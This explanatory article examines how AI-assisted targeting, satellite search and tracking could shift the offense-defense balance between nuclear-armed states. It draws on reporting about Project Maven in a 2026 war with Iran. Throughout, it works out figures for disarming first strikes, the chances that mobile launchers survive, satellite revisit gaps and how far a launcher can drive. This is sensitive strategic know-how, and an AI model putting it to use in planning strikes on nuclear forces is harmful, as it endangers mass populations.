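# How faster military operations through AI could change the offense-defense balance between nuclear-armed states

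## What is the offense-defense balance between nuclear-armed states?

In international relations, the offense-defense balance describes how hard it is to gain by attacking compared with how hard it is to prevent that gain. For most of the concept's history, the gain was land. Between nuclear-armed states, it is the ability to attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that no opponent has that ability.

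Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to this balance because it speeds up finding and tracking weapons, intercepting missiles and interpreting warnings. Some of these tasks help attackers and others help defenders, often with the same software, and analysts disagree about the net effect. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), if AI favors offense, states will find force easier to use and fear it more, making arms races and war more likely. CNAS added that AI may stabilize relations if it favors defense.

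### Jervis's definition and the cost ratio

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the offense-defense balance its standard definition in 1978. Offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. The dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, because each state can protect itself without frightening the others much. It worsens as offense gains the advantage, until even a state that wants only to keep what it has feels pressure to attack.

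Jervis split the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attacking forces. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait. The two answers usually both favor offense or both favor defense, but they can differ. A state might be able to shelter its exposed bombers cheaply over five years, yet still have a strong reason to use them in a crisis next week before it loses them.

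Later writers mostly kept the comparison of costs and left out timing. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need to spend $3 million to win, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors defense. Military planners use a similar measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons.

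The term has since spread beyond armies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in cyberattacks and biological threats. Blagden (2021), however, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asked whether technology, geography and human factors combine into a meaningful balance at all. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists uses of the term that refer to spending, damage, vulnerability, coercion or difficulty, and casts doubt on how useful a single verdict for one side is. That doubt applies to nuclear forces too, since a technology that exposes truck-mounted missiles may not affect submarines.

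### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that a fixed ratio also assumes the balance stays the same as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attacking forces just beat $1 million of defending forces, a constant 3-to-1 ratio implies that $6 million would just beat $2 million. But the ratio may change as spending grows. For example, if a state can only afford to wall off half its border, attackers can go around the wall, so the state gains little protection. If it spent twice as much, it could close the whole border and gain far more than twice the protection.

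They therefore treat the balance as varying with investment. If the attacker invests A and the defender invests D, the attacker can expect a level of success F(A, D). The balance for a chosen level of success is D divided by the smallest A that achieves it against that D. A larger ratio means an easier attack, and the ratio can rise or fall as D grows.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, equal increases in investment by both sides first help the attacker exploit gaps, then help the defender fill them. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the model, an attack could come at any of ten points along a front, each point holds at most one unit of force per side, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender cannot tell where the attack will fall, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many points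 as it can. With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at each point and 0.8 of the attacker's unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

Missile defense came out differently. Their example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Let each interceptor hit its missile with probability P, let each missile that gets through hit the ship with probability Q, and let the defender spread D interceptors evenly over A missiles. The expected number of hits is

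Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, the defender fires ten interceptors, and half of the attacking missiles hit. If both sides fire a hundred and the same share gets through, fifty hit instead of five. The damage depends on how many missiles hit, as it would for a city, so increasing both sides' missiles equally helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could ever launch interceptors densely enough to reverse this trend, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

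Garfinkel and Dafoe treat AI largely as an increase in quantity, arguing that progress in AI and robotics in effect multiplies the weapons a state can field and the software flaws it can find. Faster image analysis plausibly has a similar effect, since a program that reads ten times as many satellite pictures in a day does the work of a much larger staff. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how many gaps the defender still has. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't model a hunt for nuclear launchers, so their result is a reason not to assume that AI always favors the same side, but it doesn't show which side AI would favor in such a hunt.

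*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model that Dafoe helped develop. In the model, states do best when defense is strong. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a strong advantage, because deterring attack takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. A very strong offense brings more wars, but shorter and cheaper ones. That last finding is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, because a short nuclear war could also be the most destructive war in history. The finding about a middling balance is easier to apply, since a state that only partly trusts its deterrent has reason to keep spending on it.

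### Why nuclear weapons reverse the labels

No state can reliably shield its cities from a large nuclear attack. Their protection comes from the attacker knowing that its own cities would be destroyed in return. Jervis concluded that this has the same effects as a strong advantage for defense: protection is fairly cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by striking first.

Jervis's scheme classes ballistic missile submarines as defensive, even though they cannot hold ground or stop an invading army. These submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and depend on staying undetected. They can destroy cities, but a state that used this threat for conquest would invite the destruction of its own cities, so the submarines are useful mainly for preserving the status quo.

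Missile defense may help an attacker. A system too limited to stop a full attack might still stop a weakened one, so its owner could strike first, destroy most of the opponent's missiles on the ground, and intercept the retaliation. Interceptors around missile fields, however, protect a state's ability to retaliate. For this reason, Jervis noted, some arms controllers of his time opposed defenses for cities but favored them for missile sites.

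Jervis's view that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets is now out of date. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Submarine missiles are still no use for hunting other submarines, so two states that kept all their weapons at sea could each feel safe. But submarine missiles are now a first-strike weapon as well as a deterrent against a state that keeps its missiles in silos.

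A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) lists weapon stores, launch sites, airfields, communications and the leadership among the targets. A disarming first strike is a counterforce strike that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

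A counterforce strike that destroys some of an opponent's nuclear weapons limits the damage in a war that is coming anyway, but a disarming strike requires near certainty of destroying all of them. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that nuclear-armed states have tried to hold each other's arsenals at risk throughout the nuclear age, but none has ever attacked another's operational arsenal.

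Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. This applies Jervis's question about timing to nuclear forces. The answer depends partly on whether the forces themselves make striking first better than striking second. Loss distinguishes that calculation from crisis stability, which also includes psychology and perception. Two leaders with survivable forces can still frighten each other into a mistake. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

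### How each part of a nuclear force survives

Survivability is the likelihood that a weapon or command post remains usable after an attack. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* describes how the United States and Russia have spent heavily on survivability, putting weapons in silos, on trucks and trains, in submarines and on bombers. Each type of deployment has different weaknesses.

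A silo is a reinforced concrete tube in the ground with a missile inside. Its location is known, so it has to be able to withstand an attack. Engineers measure its hardness by the blast pressure it can take, and extra hardness can cancel out an opponent's accuracy. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026), a text about the American and Soviet arsenals, gives the example of a silo hardened to 2,000 pounds per square inch, against which a missile of unchanged accuracy and explosive power probably loses its counterforce value. Figures from Lieber and Press show that the advantage has since shifted from hardness to accuracy.

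A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile and can move between hiding places. It has little armor and survives because the attacker does not know where it is, or knows only where it was an hour ago. A submarine at sea also survives by concealment. In harbor it is about as exposed as any other ship, so Leitenberg classes naval bases, along with large airbases, as soft targets.

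Bombers on a runway are also easy to destroy. They depend on taking off quickly, so the crews have to get warning, reach the aircraft and fly clear before the warheads land. Stealth helps a bomber get past air defenses later, but doesn't protect it while it is parked.

All of these weapons depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and give or withhold nuclear orders. A missile that survives an attack may never be used to retaliate if the launch order doesn't get through. According to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, technological change has made arsenals around the world, and especially their command systems, less survivable.

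Alert levels change these odds, sometimes within hours. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack would destroy 99 percent of those in garages but only 80 percent of those on the road. With 30 on the road, about seven launchers survive. With 70 on the road, about fourteen survive, without the state buying any new missiles. Sending submarines to sea or putting bomber crews on standby works in the same way. But an opponent watching these moves may see them as preparations for an attack.

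A state cannot disperse its silos, but it can adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) puts the flight time of submarine-launched missiles to most silos at 7 to 13 minutes. A state that can fire within that time depends on its sensors being right rather than on its silos surviving the attack.

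### The arithmetic of survivors

To see how good a disarming first strike has to be, suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that two or fewer survive |
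|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Destroying 95 percent of targets would be a major success in a conventional war, but against 100 nuclear launchers it would leave five on average, with less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the rate from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the chance of complete success about sixtyfold. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore greatly help an attacker that was already very good but barely help a mediocre one.

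Getting to 99 percent is hard because p is the product of four probabilities. The attacker has to find the launcher, keep track of it, deliver a weapon before it moves and destroy it. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the attack destroys about 96 percent of the launchers, and the chance that none survives is below 2 percent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) similarly argues that finding and tracking one target is much easier than finding and tracking all of a country's mobile systems in the time available.

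Silos are easier to attack because their locations are known. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, and each warhead had the 1985 chance of about 9 percent of destroying its target, about 182 silos would survive. At 90 percent, 20 would survive. Firing two warheads at each silo at 90 percent would leave two, if the warheads succeed or fail independently.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Launchers share radio links, maintenance crews, movement habits and a chain of command, and a flaw in any of these exposes many of them at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has found a flaw that lets it destroy all 100 launchers. Suppose also that its chance of destroying each launcher is otherwise slightly lower than before, so the overall chance per launcher is still 95 percent. The average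 number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 10 percent. If all the launchers survive or are destroyed together, the average is again five, but the chance that none survives is 95 percent. A state that counts only its expected survivors can therefore badly misjudge its own safety. This risk of shared failure is also why planners worry so much about command systems.

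The attacker's strikes also share weaknesses. In that extreme case, there is also a 5 percent chance that all 100 launchers survive and fire back. Nobody can rehearse the attack at full scale, so p is an estimate, and any error in it probably applies to every launcher. Software adds to this risk because a program that mistakes a certain decoy for a launcher will tend to repeat the mistake wherever that decoy appears.

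No formula determines how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Loss holds that even one operational warhead could do unacceptable damage, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* goes further, arguing that even a low probability that a single weapon survives could be enough. On that view, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher is still deterred, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. An attacker prepared to absorb retaliation from two launchers would have a 92 percent chance of an acceptable result (last column of the table). The forces are the same in both cases. Only the leader's view of what damage is unacceptable differs, and that view can change quickly. In peacetime, a leader compares retaliation by the surviving weapons with no war at all, but a leader convinced that an attack is coming compares it with a strike by the opponent's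 full arsenal. Loss warns that a first strike that is merely good enough might then seem warranted.

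## How much time does AI save in military operations?

AI has cut some military staff work from hours to seconds. The time between spotting a target and hitting it has shrunk much less, because much of that time is spent waiting for an aircraft, flying and getting permission to strike. The fullest public evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Most of the figures come from officials, software vendors and unnamed sources, and they measure different things.

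### Where the time goes in a kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps involved in attacking a target: collecting images and signals, processing them, identifying the target, deciding to attack, assigning a weapon, getting the weapon there and assessing the damage.

AI does little to speed up intelligence collection, because a satellite can observe a target only when its orbit brings it into view, and a drone has to survive long enough to observe it. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* reports that the US lost 24 MQ-9 Reapers, the Air Force's long-endurance surveillance drones, in the Iran campaign.

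AI probably saves the most time in processing. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI program for intelligence and targeting, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, software that merges data feeds saves more time than software that recognizes tanks. Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, does both. By 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources on one map.

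Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and a person confirms or rejects each one. Deciding to attack takes as long as law, policy and the commander require. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, describes a targeting process in which people used to act at six points. With Maven, computers replace them at three and people only supervise at a fourth, though a commander still makes the final decision to strike.

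The time needed to assign a weapon to a target varies widely. When a target turns up unexpectedly, software can rank nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. In one 2025 US Air Force test of tools for this kind of planning, AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more favorable and rates the software as about as accurate as people.

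AI had a clearer advantage in a later test. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were workable 97 percent of the time, versus 48 percent for people's plans. But this compares the best tool with typical human performance, and staff in the simulation had to add the effects of weather by hand.

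Planned air strikes are far slower. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a standard US cycle that runs 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. Developing and ranking targets takes about 24 of those hours, choosing weapons and allotting aircraft about 30, and writing the orders about six, with some overlap. They think software could write the orders and allot aircraft, much as parcel companies schedule deliveries, but that experienced people will still need to choose weapons and tactics. The main obstacle is that much of the necessary data sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Commanders can skip the cycle for an urgent target, but they keep only a few aircraft on call.

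Choosing a target faster does not shorten the weapon's flight time, and a subsonic cruise missile covers about 15 kilometers a minute. After the strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), but those reports depend on someone observing the target again.

### A time budget

Suppose, for illustration, that analysis takes 20 minutes, followed by 10 for approval and 20 for weapon flight. Faster analysis could then save at most 20 of the 50 minutes.

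| Case | Analysis | Approval | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 min | 10 min | 20 min | 50 min |
| AI does the analysis | 1 min | 10 min | 20 min | 31 min |
| AI analysis and a one-minute approval | 1 min | 1 min | 20 min | 22 min |
| AI analysis and a weapon already nearby | 1 min | 10 min | 5 min | 16 min |
| AI analysis, with the saved time spent on review | 1 min | 29 min | 20 min | 50 min |

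Cutting analysis from 20 minutes to one makes that step 20 times faster but the whole process only 1.6 times faster. Even if analysis were instant, the other steps would still take 30 minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took. To go much faster, the attacker has to shorten the review or keep weapons closer to the target, and keeping weapons close takes aircraft and fuel.

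The value of saving 19 minutes depends on the target. If a missile launcher stays in place for 40 minutes after a drone spots it, the 31-minute chain is fast enough to hit it, but the 50-minute chain is too slow. If the launcher leaves after 25 minutes, both are too slow. The time saved hardly matters for a strike on a building, since it doesn't move.

Staff can use the time AI saves either to respond sooner or to check their plans for longer, a choice shown in the last row of the table that enthusiasts for speed tend to overlook. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this point about ammunition supply, and it also applies to targeting.

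### Acting sooner, handling more targets and reacting without a person

The time budget shows how quickly a military can act on one target. The number of targets it can handle per hour, which people often confuse with this speed, can improve far more. If a team analyzes one target at a time, cutting the analysis from 20 minutes to one raises its output from three targets an hour to 60. That is a twentyfold increase, even though the total time to hit each target falls only by a factor of 1.6.

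Targets then wait for an officer to approve the strikes. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target can approve six an hour, so approving 60 an hour takes either ten officers or one-minute reviews. Each approved target also needs a weapon.

For nuclear forces, handling many targets at once probably matters more than handling each one faster. In a disarming first strike, hitting launchers one after another would warn the crews of the remaining launchers, even if the strikes came quickly.

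Systems that react without a person remove the approval step, and they are much older than Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot and Aegis, air defense systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Such systems work at machine speed, meaning they sense, analyze or respond faster than people can follow step by step. A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and a "human on the loop" if a person supervises and can step in. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues for moving between these arrangements as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change.

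Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Manson told Hendrix that Pentagon policy is looser than such statements imply. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean that people supervise strikes instead of approving each one. The defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used AI in Iran for intelligence analysis and planning, and that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" for now.

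### What Maven did in the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson, who gave Hendrix the same count, was more careful, saying the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". The attackers also chose when to start, so they could prepare a target list in advance. The first-day count is therefore better evidence of how many weapons they had ready than of how quickly they could find new targets.

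The pace then fell. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This fits a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks.

Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which draws on an excerpt from Manson's book, gives a much larger number. It cites officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery, who said that image recognition raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000. Strikes in Iran actually averaged about 7 percent of that. The 5,000 figure probably describes how many targets the system could process, and something other than processing must have limited the number of strikes.

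One limit was the supply of targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A count of targets struck also does not show how many of them were missile launchers.

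The most cited staffing figure comes from exercises described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which found that about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a hundredfold saving in staff, but it does not mean that each strike was a hundred times faster. An opinion article in the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reports a claim by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and took one person two weeks in 2026. This would cut labor by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,300, but the claim comes from the company selling the software.

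There is little good evidence on how many minutes AI saves between detecting a target and striking it. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran*, reports that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from target acquisition to completion. The figure comes from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, and Akita mentions no official confirmation. A subsonic cruise missile would cover about 170 kilometers in that time, so either the weapons were already close, they were much faster, or the timing started after launch. The centre also said that before the attack, AI did in about 90 minutes work that would take 328 analysts 100 days, but even if that is true, the 90 minutes are not part of the reported strike time.

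Other claims about AI's speed can't be taken as strike times. Cooper said AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", but DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* shows that he was talking about sifting data. According to Al-Monitor, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken of compressing a whole kill chain from hours to seconds, which is impossible if the weapon has to fly any significant distance.

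The most specific claim is about passing intelligence to aircraft crews rather than choosing targets. C4ISRNET's *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that, according to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, getting top-secret intelligence to crews used to take 20 to 30 minutes. With AI tools that converted it to a lower classification, it took two or three seconds. Conley credited the tools with saving many aircraft from Iranian defenses.

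The Pentagon has released figures on how much its staff used Maven, including a roughly 45-fold increase in peak daily use of generative AI. But it declined to give examples of what the software did in Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

### Errors and rushed review

Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Probasco. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

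Review at that pace makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one person's account, and most of those detections may have been right. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources staff check before anyone could judge whether its vetting is adequate.

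The worst known error of the Iran war came on its first day, when a US strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 and Klare at more than 170, and in both counts most were children. According to the preliminary US assessment that Klare describes, intelligence maps still marked the site as part of a military base, and the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

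According to that account, the main fault was an old map. Faster processing does not correct this kind of mistake and can lead to a strike based on it sooner. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike, because finding a vehicle does not establish who is in it. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm laborers on their way home. Two died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

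AI could plausibly reduce errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners working from separate copies of the same spreadsheet, so a site moved to the no-strike list in one copy can remain a target in another. A shared, current database would fix that. However, Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong, although the software has improved a lot since.

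Missed targets matter more in a nuclear war than they did in Iran, where planners could put a missed launcher on the next day's list. In a disarming first strike, a launcher that the software overlooked, or that a hurried reviewer mistook for a truck, could fire back within minutes.

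## Can faster search and tracking expose mobile missiles?

Faster search makes mobile launchers easier to find, especially in a small country. Finding all of them at the same moment in a country the size of Russia or China is much harder, and no state has shown it can. Success depends on how often satellites pass over, whether software can follow one truck among thousands, and how far that truck can drive before a weapon arrives. It also depends on how the launchers' owner responds, which AI can help with too.

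### The case that hiding no longer works

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. The International Security policy brief based on the article lists three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening it, hiding it and keeping many weapons. Lieber and Press think all three are becoming less effective. Accurate warheads can now destroy most hardened silos, better sensors can search for hidden launchers, and arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find.

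Lieber and Press used a hypothetical search for North Korea's mobile launchers, which Loss summarizes, as their test case for hiding. They calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight radar drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could watch about 97 percent of the roads continuously.

Even this coverage leaves gaps. Fifty passes a day is one every 29 minutes on average, and a launcher driving at 40 km/h can cover 19 kilometers in that time. If 100 launchers were scattered at random along the roads and drones had 97 percent of the roads in view, three launchers would be out of sight on average, and the chance that all 100 were in view at once would be about 5 percent.

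North Korea is also an easy case. China has about 80 times its area, and drones watching China would have to fly much deeper into defended airspace. Loss's main objection is that the calculation counts every launcher a sensor captures as recognized, although recognizing a launcher may be harder than capturing it on a sensor. Lieber and Press concede in the policy brief that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

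### Seeing a launcher from space

A camera satellite needs daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that this rules out about 70 percent of all hours over land. They checked a year of hourly weather at four US submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

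The other limit is revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next. In 2024 the US company Planet had 21 SkySat camera satellites, which together photographed a given spot about six times a day. In the four hours between visits, a launcher could drive 160 kilometers.

Radar works at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground by combining the echoes a satellite collects as it moves along its orbit, which gives a small antenna the sharpness of a much larger one. Moving-target radar detects moving vehicles by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by their motion. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift than a truck's does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars traveling as slowly as 8 km/h. A launcher that parks disappears from moving-target radar, and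 the searcher must then find it in SAR pictures among other parked vehicles.

Continuous radar coverage used to be too expensive. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the network could have imaged a given area at 1-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Reaching 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing about $1 billion.

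Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE had 18 of them in 2024, and each cost $5 million to $10 million. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study, so matching the capacity of all 21 would take about 2,100 small ones, at $10 billion to $21 billion before launch costs. The 2,100 satellites would pass over any given road far more often than the 21 would, so the gaps in coverage would be much shorter.

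Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects the United States to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028 and argues that a large constellation could locate an opponent's mobile launchers. That seems right for a launcher on an open road, but whether software could identify it as a launcher is a separate question.

### Telling a launcher from a truck

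Human analysts couldn't review all the images from thousands of satellites, so a search on this scale depends on automated image recognition. Programs learn to recognize launchers from labeled examples. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that states probably have plenty of examples, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. The speed and weight of many launchers are public too. Winter-Levy thinks AI could make the areas an attacker has to search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller.

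Even very accurate software can produce many false targets when real ones are rare. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a program could mistake other vehicles for launchers just 0.01 percent of the time and still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. If the search covered 100 launchers and a million other vehicles in total, the same program would produce about 100 false targets, or one per launcher.

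Knowing where to look therefore matters as much as having good software. According to Loss, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 15 US intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Iraq's Scud missile launchers might use. Searching only these areas excludes most of the trucks that could cause false alarms, but it also misses any launcher that has left its usual area.

False targets use up weapons and may make a leader doubt the whole target list. A program can be wrong without giving any sign of it, as the US Air Force found with an experimental one that Fetter and Sankaran describe. The program had learned to spot a single missile using a sensor pointed at an angle. When testers switched in 2021 to a sensor pointed almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent.

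Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, and some of the technical limits Loss listed that year look dated. Loss's point about testing has held up better. A program that performs perfectly in simulations may fail against an opponent trying to fool it, and the only full test is a real hunt for nuclear launchers, which could start a nuclear war.

### Detecting a launcher once and keeping track of it

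A detection shows where a launcher was when the satellite took the picture. A track links that detection to later ones of the same launcher, so the searcher knows where it is now. An attacker needs a track unless its weapon can reach the detected location before the launcher leaves.

It is easy to lose track of a mobile launcher because, at each new satellite pass, the software has to identify which of the trucks in view is the one it was following. If it gets this right 99 percent of the time, the chance that it's still following the right truck after 50 passes, about a day in Lieber and Press's satellite scenario, is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. It would have lost about 39 out of 100 launchers, unless it happened to find some again. To still be following 99 of the 100 after a day, it would need to be right 99.98 percent of the time at each pass.

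More frequent passes make it easier to match a truck from one pass to the next, because it may have moved only 300 meters instead of 19 kilometers. With continuous coverage, the software can follow the truck as it drives. Tunnels, bridges and forests still interrupt the view, and a launcher and three trucks that enter a tunnel together may leave by different ends and in any order.

Combining data from different kinds of sensors, known as data fusion, can repair some of these breaks. Satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing its signal at several points, so a crew that radios headquarters after leaving a tunnel may reveal its launcher's identity. But crews can use buried cables or very short transmissions instead.

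### How far a launcher can drive before the strike arrives

Even a perfect detection goes out of date while the attacker analyzes it, approves a strike and waits for the weapon to arrive. If the launcher can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the delay:

Area = π × (speed × delay)²

In the illustrative time budget for a strike, AI cuts the delay from 50 minutes to 31. For a missile moving at up to 40 km/h, this shrinks the circle it could have reached from about 3,490 square kilometers to about 1,340. The area falls by 62 percent when the delay falls by 38 percent, because area depends on the square of the delay.

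| Delay from last sighting to impact | Farthest the launcher can drive | Area it could be in | Stretch of road, if it has only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 min | 33 km | 3,490 km² | 67 km |
| 31 min | 21 km | 1,340 km² | 41 km |
| 16 min | 11 km | 360 km² | 21 km |
| 2 min | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 2.7 km |

The circle overstates how freely the launcher can move. Heavy launchers mostly keep to roads, and many roads have bridges too weak or bends too tight for them. On a single road with no turnoffs, the attacker has to cover only 41 kilometers of road after 31 minutes. The launcher may also need to stop, and its crew has no reason to flee at top speed unless they know an attack is coming.

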